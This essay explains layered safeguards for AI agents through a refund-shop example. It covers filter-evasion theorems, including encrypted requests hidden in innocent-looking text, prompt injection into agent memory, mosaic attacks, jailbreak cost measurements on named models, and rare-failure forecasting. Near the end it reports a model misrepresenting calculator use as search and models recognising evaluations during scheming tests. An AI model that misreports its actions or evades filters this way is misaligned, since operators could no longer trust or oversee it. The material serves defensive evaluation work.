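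If the shop ran several copies of its agent with shared case notes, the other copies might treat one wrongly approved refund as a precedent. The experiments give the shop good reason to keep the agents from reading each other's decisions, and to delete blocked claims from the notes instead of just labelling them.

### Traffic that skips a layer

So far, every attempt has had to get past both the agent and the checker. In practice, someone may connect the agent to a new messaging app and forget to connect the checker. Suppose 5% of conversations and 5% of fraud attempts arrive through that app, so the checker's coverage is 95%.

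Of the 2,000 attempts, 1,900 go through both layers, and 5.8% of those succeed, giving 110 refunds. The other 100 come through the app and are checked only by the agent, which accepts 20. The total is 130 refunds, or at most $6,500 with the cap. A better checker could reduce only the 110, because the other 20 claims never reach it. If fraudsters noticed that claims succeed more often through the app and all switched to it, 400 refunds would go out, at a cost of up to $20,000.

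Anthropic found a much larger gap in its own coverage and disclosed it in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company began releasing models protected by its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 it ran none of these classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with them. In total, they produced around 133 million exchanges.

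The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so two layers failed together and there were no logs to show that the blocking was off. Screening the contractors might have added another layer, but Anthropic left that to outside vendors, many of which could not have kept out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of them.

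After finding the gap, Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people on these platforms had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

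The review was reassuring about those exchanges but much less so about Anthropic's earlier assessment. That assessment, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, rated the risk from the company's models as "very low" and left out the contractor platforms. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) changed the February rating to "low". The Next Web quotes the company as also seeing an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agreed that this was the right worry and pointed out that such mistakes tend to last a long time. The post adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may instead have found a way around them.

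Red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, but they could not have revealed this gap because they were testing how well the classifiers worked when switched on. For the contractor traffic, the classifiers' miss rate was 100%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents, and building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

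### Making layers fail differently

Dung and Mai argue that a safeguard with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one whose weaknesses are already common. Suppose the shop can afford one more layer to reduce the 116 refunds that pass both the agent and the checker. One option is a second checker that also reads the conversation. It misses only the 5% of attempts with convincing photos, which leaves 100 refunds. The other option is a crude program that ignores the conversation and looks for links between the account and past frauds, such as a shared address. It misses 40% of attempts, but convincing photos don't affect it. If its failures are independent of the other layers' failures, it leaves only 46 refunds.

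The program does better because it uses different information. Using a different model for each layer is a weaker remedy. Bensalem and colleagues warn that when several layers depend on one language model, a single adversarial prompt can defeat them all. They recommend using different models and basing at least one layer on something other than a language model. But they still expect some overlap in failures between different language models, because leading models learn from much of the same text and every layer examines the same plan.

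Layers can also examine the same exchange in different ways, like the probe and classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined. A hard limit such as the refund cap differs even more, because it doesn't depend on any judgement of the text.

Finally, the layers need separate controls. If one setting can turn off both the checker and its log, the shop may not notice for months that they are off. The shop can keep the log in the refund tool and have the tool reject any payment that lacks the checker's approval. Then, if someone connects a new app and forgets to include the checker, customers who use the app will get no refunds. They will complain, and the shop will probably find the fault the same day.

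### Whether layers breed false confidence

People may take less care when they know that other safeguards exist. An extra layer that can only block refunds can't increase the number of wrongful ones if everyone else behaves as before. But suppose the clerk used to miss 5% of the false claims above $50, and now relaxes because the checker has already approved everything that arrives. If the checker lets through 10% of those false claims and the clerk misses 60% of the ones that remain, 6% succeed, so adding the checker has increased wrongful refunds.

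This is a real drawback of layering, but the shop can reduce it by hiding the checker's verdict from the clerk and occasionally adding a test claim to see whether the clerk is paying attention. The checker is still worth keeping for smaller claims, which no clerk reviews. Even if the agent accepted every false claim it received, a checker that missed 10% would let through only half as many as the trained agent accepts without a checker.

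False confidence does more damage when it affects how much risk the shop decides to take. A manager who trusts the product rule expects 40 wrongful refunds a year and might conclude that the shop can afford to raise the cap to $250, since 40 refunds of $250 total $10,000. With the shared failure, there would be 116 wrongful refunds, which could lose the shop $29,000. The manager should therefore assume that the layers can fail together until tests show otherwise, and count a layer's protection only for traffic shown to pass through it.

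## Why some risk remains in learned systems

The shop could keep lowering its losses by adding layers that fail in different ways. But researchers have given several reasons to expect that no set of safeguards will reduce a learned system's risk to zero. Some of these reasons are theorems and others are observations about how language models work, and they differ considerably in how strongly they support this conclusion.

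### Nobody can write down everything the agent should do

The shop can fully specify that refunds above $50 need a clerk's approval, but it can't fully specify what it means to treat customers reasonably. Suppose it trains the agent to refuse refunds after thirty days, and on day 31 a customer writes about a heater that caught fire. The agent would follow the rule and refuse, and the manager would be appalled. The shop could add an exception for dangerous products, but that wouldn't cover a customer who had spent the whole thirty days in hospital.

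Bengio and colleagues report that developers still find it hard to specify behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it reliably across real uses. Human ratings don't solve this, because raters may be inconsistent or all overlook the same thing. Where the specification has gaps, a language model generalises from its training, and nobody can tell in advance how it will behave.

Short lists of rules have the same weakness. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, recalls Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which were brief, fixed and meant to be complete. Asimov's plots depend on cases the laws didn't settle.

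Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a filter can only enforce the policy somebody wrote, and that policy may be wrong. Some risk would therefore remain even with perfect enforcement. They add that a cautious policy can also cause harm. For example, a security tool might withhold the unfamiliar idea its user needed to recognise a flaw. They offer this as a possibility and don't claim that any particular filter has done it.

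No test can show that the agent always behaves as intended, because the shop has no complete statement of its intentions to test against. This limits what the shop can claim about the agent, but it doesn't mean the agent often goes wrong. The shop's clerks also work without a complete specification, and they usually do what the shop intends.

### Making bad behaviour rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, making a bad behaviour very rare gives little protection against someone who chooses the input.

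They describe a model's output as a mixture of two parts, where α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone has typed anything:

model = α × badly behaved part + (1 − α) × well-behaved part

A prompt changes these weights. The more typical the text so far is of the badly behaved part, the more weight that part has in what comes next. Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is ten times as likely to come from the badly behaved part as from the other. After six sentences the two parts have equal weight, and after eight the badly behaved part has 99% of the weight. If the developer had made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences.

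In general, Wolf and colleagues showed that a successful prompt exists with this length, in sentences:

length = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β measures how strongly each new sentence distinguishes the two parts, and ε is how far short of fully bad behaviour the attacker will accept. Because α appears only inside a logarithm, large reductions in α add little to the length.

Some common defences also lengthen the prompt needed to produce unwanted behaviour, but such a prompt still exists. If the developer puts protective instructions at the start of every conversation, the required length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates several replies and picks the best-behaved one, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen its well-behaved part, so the user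 has to write more in total than in a single message.

The theorem makes fairly strong assumptions. The badly behaved part must stay bad whatever text comes before it, and the two parts must remain distinguishable however long the conversation runs. The model's weights must be fixed, and the analysis does not cover methods that steer the model's internal activity while it runs. Wolf and colleagues also score behaviour one sentence at a time, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

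Nobody knows how to separate a real model into two such parts. Wolf and colleagues therefore retrained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model, to be disagreeable, and used it as a stand-in for the badly behaved part. Using this copy, they found that the ordinary model stopped behaving well after about three sentences, close to what they expected from the theory. A default protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The theorem also implies that limiting message length could protect a model, but given these results, the limit would have to be very tight.

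The theorem applies only to a model that can still produce the bad behaviour. A model that never learned some piece of dangerous knowledge can't be prompted into recalling it, which is the appeal of filtering the training data. The theorem also doesn't cover checks outside the model. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) studied models and filters together in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. As they gave the filters more computing power, the share of harmful outputs fell, then levelled off above zero for every model. However, they identified harmful outputs by keywords. Keyword matching can count a refusal or a warning as harmful advice, so some of the remaining harm may be measurement error.

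### Requests that a weaker filter can't read

Operators usually want a filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. A filter as powerful as the model could be used in its place, and would itself still need checking. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, this gap in computing power is enough to defeat every such filter.

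The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares 2, divides by 77 and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the result, for a hundred rounds in all. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that a hundred rounds give the same answer as four rounds, which is 9. With numbers this small, anyone would soon notice the pattern. But if 77 is replaced by the product of two enormous primes, nobody knows a shortcut that works without the primes, and using more computers doesn't help because each round needs the result of the one before.

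The argument then runs as follows:

1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only someone who solves the puzzle can read it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent messages makes many random choices of wording. The attacker uses the digits to make those choices, so the program writes an ordinary-looking message from which the digits can be recovered.
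3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. Without solving it, the filter can't distinguish this message from a truly innocent one, so it must either pass both or block both.
4. The model has more time. It recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, reads the request and carries it out.

Ball and colleagues proved related results under other cryptographic assumptions. In the table, a filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its task's size.

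| What the filter checks | What must exist for the proof to hold | Filters defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Time-lock puzzles | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Requests, where the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse | All efficient filters |
| Requests, where the model has a published key for encrypting messages to it | Public-key encryption | All efficient filters |
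| Replies | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient filters, including some more powerful than the model |

Nobody has proved that these cryptographic tools are secure, but much of modern security depends on them. The result about replies also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can directly check how harmful a reply is. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

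Step 4 is the weak point in applying this proof to real systems. Ball and colleagues designed the model in the proof to search a customer's choice of words for hidden puzzles, which an ordinary model doesn't do, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They have shown that no efficient filter of this kind can protect every possible model, but not that any model now in use can get past its filter.

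Their defence is that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to matter. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and move digital money) by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Some evidence also suggests that outsiders could plant hidden behaviour in a model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data made a model respond to particular prompts with unwanted outputs. This behaviour is far simpler than solving hidden puzzles, but the finding weakens the assumption that a model would never cooperate with an attacker.

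Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which leave open whether a filter could work well for a particular model. The theorems also don't rule out probes, which read the model's activations and might detect a disguised request once the model has decoded it. If the shop's supplier upgrades the model, the new version may understand disguised requests that the old filter can't, so the shop should make sure that its filter can understand them too.

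### Instructions and data in the same text

Prompt injection depends on a simpler feature of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, perhaps in the surname box, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the website's own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command.

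Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's report all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to favour its real instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks. David C thinks all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't naturally make it.

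Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer powers tricks it into acting for them. They can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone can fix them in the same way. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that injected instructions can persist in an agent's stored memory, so the confusion can last beyond one conversation. At the shop, a line hidden in an attachment could end up in the agent's notes on a customer and take effect weeks later.

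This explains why the model has no guaranteed boundary, but not how often it will be confused. A clerk reads the manager's memos and the customers' letters with the same eyes, and seldom mistakes one for the other. A model might learn to be just as dependable, and the newest ones do resist many known attacks. David C says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be completely solved. The argument also applies only to the model, since designs such as CaMeL create a boundary in the surrounding software.

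Amer and colleagues point out that people want models to respond to what they read, so stricter separation tends to make an agent less useful, as tests of CaMeL also showed.

### Good and bad uses of the same answer

Harmful requests can get through a filter even when they aren't worded to evade it. Suppose 1,000 customers send the shop the same sentence about a missing parcel, and 100 of them are lying. A filter that uses only the sentence has to treat them all alike, so it will either let the 100 liars through or turn away the 900 honest customers. A more powerful classifier wouldn't help, because the text is identical in both groups.

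Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem on a larger scale. A model's skill at writing code helps attackers as well as programmers, and an identity check doesn't show what a user intends.

A person can also combine several permitted outputs, each harmless alone, into something harmful. Amer and colleagues cite earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues on these "mosaic" attacks. At the shop, one customer might ask how large a refund the agent can issue without a clerk, another what proof it needs for a broken item, and a third how it handles repeat claims. These are all reasonable questions that honest customers ask. But someone who collected the answers would have a fairly good guide to committing fraud without attracting a clerk's attention. If the shop's policy judges each reply separately, every reply complies with it.

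An operator can reduce this problem by looking across conversations, as the refund tool does when it adds up a customer's payments over 30 days. But an attacker may spread the questions over several accounts, ask different companies' models, or find some of the answers in a library, and no single operator can see all of that.

People may not be able to assemble every harm this way. They have to know which parts they need and how to fit them together, and someone who knows that much may not need much help from a model. When a harm depends on one or two very difficult steps, a developer can still greatly reduce the risk by blocking those steps, even if all the easy ones are freely available.

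### Models that keep changing

What a developer learned about one model, including how well a given safeguard works on it, may not hold for the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on pre-release tests at the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected. Developers might be able to reverse this trend, unlike the limits that the theorems describe.

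### What a perfect filter would require

Amer and colleagues examine when perfect filtering is possible. They consider a model that can produce any text, and a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, which means that some procedure can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether an output is permitted.

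A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because a program can search for them, but a ban on programs that would ever do something harmful is undecidable. Pérez-Acle illustrates why with a program that checks even numbers one after another and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians had not settled the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running the program for a million steps without incident doesn't prove that the next step is safe. A general procedure for recognising safe programs would have to settle every question of this kind, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no such procedure exists. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI guardrails from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

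If a policy is undecidable, every filter for it gets infinitely many outputs wrong, but nearly all of these might be texts that no one will ever produce.

### Worst cases and everyday use

Suppose the shop approves a list of 2,000 replies that cover 99% of what its agent needs to say. A filter that passes only those replies never lets a forbidden one through, and it blocks a permitted one at most 1% of the time. Amer and colleagues show that such a finite list exists for any policy, any pattern of use and any average error rate above zero. But somebody has to judge every reply on the list, and for an undecidable policy no single procedure can do this for every possible list.

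Pérez-Acle found something similar in simulations with 2.2 million random programs. The theoretical obstacle rarely arose by chance, and Pérez-Acle describes it as "adversarial rather than typical". Unfortunately, attackers aren't random. Amer and colleagues express this as a minimum loss, which holds however rarely the filter is wrong on average:

expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by attackers × attackers' success rate × loss per success

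At the shop, attackers account for one conversation in 500. Including cases where fake photos fooled both the agent and the checker, 5.8% of their attempts got past both, and each success cost the shop $100 before the cap. The average loss was 1.16 cents a conversation, or $11,600 over a million conversations. Only about one conversation in 8,600 ended in a wrongful refund, yet the shop went over its limit. The shop needs to know how often people trying to defeat the safeguards succeed, because the theorems about worst cases don't tell it how much it will lose, and a low average error doesn't show that it is safe.

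### Properties that someone can guarantee

The theorems also allow exact guarantees about narrower properties. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever take a forbidden action. But Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every forbidden action without interfering with permitted ones, if someone has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it before it happens. The refund tool's $50 cap works as a monitor of this kind.

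The monitor's guarantee doesn't cover harm from the content of a permitted action. The agent routinely sends messages, and whether a message misleads a customer depends on its meaning. To judge that, the monitor would need to solve the same problem as the filter.

Restricting the system can also make exact checking possible. If a program has to finish within a fixed number of steps, a checker can determine what it does by running it in isolation. This may be slow, because Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run some programs for almost all of the time allowed. Engineers can also prove properties of a particular program without a method that works for all programs, as they have for a small operating-system kernel.

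Often a gatekeeper doesn't need to classify everything. Pérez-Acle suggests a list that includes everything the gatekeeper must allow and nothing it must refuse, and that may include or leave out anything else. The shop could automatically refund small orders that the courier has confirmed as lost, since it clearly owes those customers their money. It could refuse claims for orders that don't exist and send doubtful cases to the clerk. It would then have a dependable rule for part of its work without having to define which customers deserve a refund.

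### When incomplete protection is enough

The shop set its tolerable level at $10,000 a year, so proof that some fraud will always get through doesn't count against using the agent. Amer and colleagues recommend writing requirements about meaning or effect as tolerated error rates, for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker. Nobody can guarantee, by inspecting the agent's replies, that it will never mislead a customer. The shop could instead require that no more than one reply in 10,000 misstates the returns policy, and then check whether the agent meets that standard.

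David C similarly advises people buying protection against prompt injection to be wary of any supplier that claims to stop it, and to look for one that understands how its product reduces the risk.

How much the remaining gaps matter depends on how much harm a single failure can do. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A refund agent with a $50 cap can tolerate many failures, but an agent with access to medical records can tolerate very few.

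## Testing the safeguards and bounding how often they fail

The shop has to measure its own agent's failure rate, because no theorem provides one. The $50 cap makes this easier. A loss of $10,000 a year is 200 wrongful refunds of $50, and the shop expects 2,000 attempts, so its safeguards can miss one attempt in ten. This calculation leaves out larger claims that the clerk wrongly approves. The tests have to show whether the true miss rate is below 10%.

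### From a claim to a stopping rule

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans when to test them again, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The Institute had the misuse of leading models in mind, but a shop can follow the same steps.

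A security requirement should be testable, and "the agent is secure" is not. The Institute suggests that a requirement should also name the attackers it covers and the assumptions behind it. For example, the shop might write that a customer with one account and no inside help will get a wrongful refund in at most 10% of attempts, through any channel that reaches the agent. This doesn't cover dishonest employees, so a good result would be no evidence about them.

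The shop then tests each layer separately. It writes 500 false claims and sends them to the agent with the checker switched off. Suppose the agent accepts 100, which then go to the checker. If the checker misses 29 of them, the joint miss rate is 29 in 500, or 5.8%. From the separate results, the shop can also see how much protection would remain if one layer stopped working.

Next it tests the whole system through the same routes customers use, because a fault may lie in how the parts connect, as with the messaging app that bypassed the checker. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. It finds that today's evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and don't cover everything around the model, such as access controls.

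A fixed list of claims tests the system only against fraudsters who try once and give up. To test it against those who keep trying, the shop needs red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. The testers should see each reply, change their approach and try again, and some of them should know how the safeguards work. The Institute advises developers to have outsiders either run such tests or assess the results. People who built a filter tend to test it for the weaknesses they already had in mind.

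The shop fixes the number of attempts and the pass mark before testing starts. Otherwise a tester could carry on until the results looked good. Even if the safeguards missed 15% of attempts, which is too many, a tester who kept going would see 30 caught in a row after about 870 attempts on average. If the shop repairs the agent after a failure, it needs new cases for the next test, because the repaired agent will probably catch the old ones.

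### Success rates, attempts and cost

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of attempts that get past it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports this share for single attempts to get help with weapons. In November 2026, 5.7% of chemical weapons attempts got past the safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% got past those on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

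Attackers can try more than once, though. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time at the higher rate and 13% of the time at the lower one. In the older finding that Bengio and colleagues reported, attacks on models released up to July 2025 succeeded about half the time within ten tries, which would correspond to 6.7% per try. Those attacks were different, so comparing that result with the newer figures doesn't show how much models have improved.

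Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending the same blocked message may never work, but someone who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. It is therefore safer to let testers keep trying and to record the attempt on which each one first succeeds.

An attacker's cost depends on the number of attempts and the price of each, and can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Few people would spend $200 working out how to get one $50 refund, but some would if the same trick then worked from twenty accounts.

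A system that refuses everybody would score perfectly on all of these measures. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this by scoring models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The shop can similarly mix genuine claims into the test and limit how many of them the agent may turn down.

Successful attacks also vary in severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use, much as security engineers already rate software flaws.

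### The price of breaking four leading models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, put these ideas into practice in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources, and built software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer designed another 500. The team tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, with 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

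Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in stages, treating each model and field separately:

1. They tried every attack on eight requests per field and kept those that worked on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests per field and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the rest on all 72 requests and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

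An attack counted as successful only if three automated graders agreed. One scored how fully the reply complied, another checked whether it answered the actual request, and the third measured how much of the expected harmful detail it contained.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
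| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too wide to be an artefact of the method, but the prices are rough. The first two are averages over all the jailbreaks the random search found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it is reliable, and many of those found were near-copies. When Timm and colleagues allowed for this, the estimates rose to between $102 and $206 per field for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology, the random search found no jailbreaks for either model.

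FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field. The technical report supports only a weaker claim, because it counts any attack that worked in at least one field. All the prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

Other limitations probably make the models look more resistant to attack than they are. When people checked a sample of 600 replies, the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks but had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. The team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and it expects these attacks to be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

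We can therefore conclude only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood this collection of attacks. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 over a cybersecurity jailbreak, since fixed. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, about two weeks after access was restored. Still, both developers had spent more than a year improving layered safeguards, and Timm and colleagues think this is why their models withstood the attacks.

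### What a clean test proves

The $14,000 figure comes from a general rule for tests in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent. Then:

chance of no misses in n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

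p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no misses in n attempts can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. If the miss rate were higher than that, n attempts without a miss would occur less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular safeguard is good enough.

| Miss rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
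| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3,000,000 |

FAR.AI used the rule to estimate how many attempts an attacker would need and what they would cost. If none of n random attacks works, then fewer than about 3 in n such attacks do, so an attacker drawing them at random should expect to try at least n/3 before one succeeds.

The shop needs only 30 caught attempts in a row, which a clerk could run in an afternoon. A developer that has to rule out a miss rate as high as one in a million needs three million. That would take more than five and a half years at one attempt a minute, day and night, and the count would start again with each new version of the model. Relying on clean tests alone is therefore impractical for the rarest and most serious failures.

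A test of 30 attempts with no misses allowed can also fail a good system. If the shop's safeguards have a true miss rate of 5.8%, well within its limit, they have only about a 17% chance of catching 30 in a row. A longer test that allows some misses is fairer. With 300 attempts, the shop can accept up to 21 misses and still be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, and safeguards that miss 5.8% will pass about 84% of the time.

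The rule assumes that the tester notices every successful attack. If graders overlook 23.6% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n, and the shop would need 40 clean attempts instead of 30. The shop can easily avoid this problem for refunds, because the payment record shows whether money went out.

Independence is harder to arrange. Thirty rewordings of one story about a missing parcel are closer to a single attempt than to thirty. Attempts by a tester who adapts aren't independent either, because each depends on the last. When testers adapt, it makes more sense to count testers than attempts. If 30 people each spend a day testing the agent and none gets a refund, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar people would succeed in a day. That result is useful, but it doesn't give the shop a miss rate per attempt.

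### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only whether an attack worked doesn't show how likely it was to work. Language models generate text partly at random, so a question that a model refused once might still produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

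The tester can ask the same question many times and count the harmful answers, or calculate the probability that the model will write one particular harmful answer. The calculation takes far less computing and works even for tiny probabilities. Most of the risk comes from the few worst questions, and a larger batch of questions will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a batch grows with the batch's size in a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful answer that only one question in n exceeds, then −log(−log Q(n)) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten worst questions in the test and extend it to larger n.

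In this invented example, a tester has tried 1,000 questions:

| Questions asked | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

Among the 1,000 questions, the one most likely to get a harmful answer does so about one time in 10,000, and each tenfold increase in the number of questions is forecast to halve the number of zeros in those odds. With a hundred times as many questions, the forecast is that one will work one time in ten. Yet someone who had asked each of the original 1,000 once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer and thought the model safe.

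The researchers tested the method on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases when predicting from 900 questions to 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the worst ten.

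A factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model, but it is better than no estimate. The bigger weakness is that the forecast depends on the test questions resembling those in later use, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. They also checked forecasts only up to a few hundred thousand questions, while popular services answer billions.

### Replaying real conversations

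A test resembles real use more closely if it consists of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a method called Deployment Simulation. The developer takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then counts how often the new replies show each kind of unwanted behaviour, to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the developer can check the forecast by running the same count on real traffic.

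OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of behaviour. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the release. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, while OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7.

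The method did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one and was about as accurate overall. The simulation did better on the behaviours that changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. It was closer in 8 of 11 of those cases.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

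The shop could replay a month of conversations, about 83,000, before switching to a new version of its agent. It would first have to disconnect the refund tool, or the test might pay out real money. OpenAI dealt with this problem for coding agents by having another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model shown a real session and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. When the team gave the simulating model more information, including the original session and the code as it was at the time, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

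A replay would be good at finding wrong answers to honest customers. It would be much weaker on fraud, because a month contains only about 170 attempts and a fraudster in an old conversation can't react to a new reply. OpenAI likewise regards replay as an addition to red teaming, and doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders seldom have access to a company's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which would still be accurate enough for a rough independent check.

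### Models that recognise a test

Another advantage of replays is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a mixture of conversations and asked it which came from an evaluation. It picked out between 98.9% and 100% of the conventional tests, mostly because of their format, such as questions worded like an exam. It flagged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, so it could hardly tell those two apart.

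A model that can spot a test when asked may otherwise pay no attention to it. But in one set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 reasoned in writing about being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

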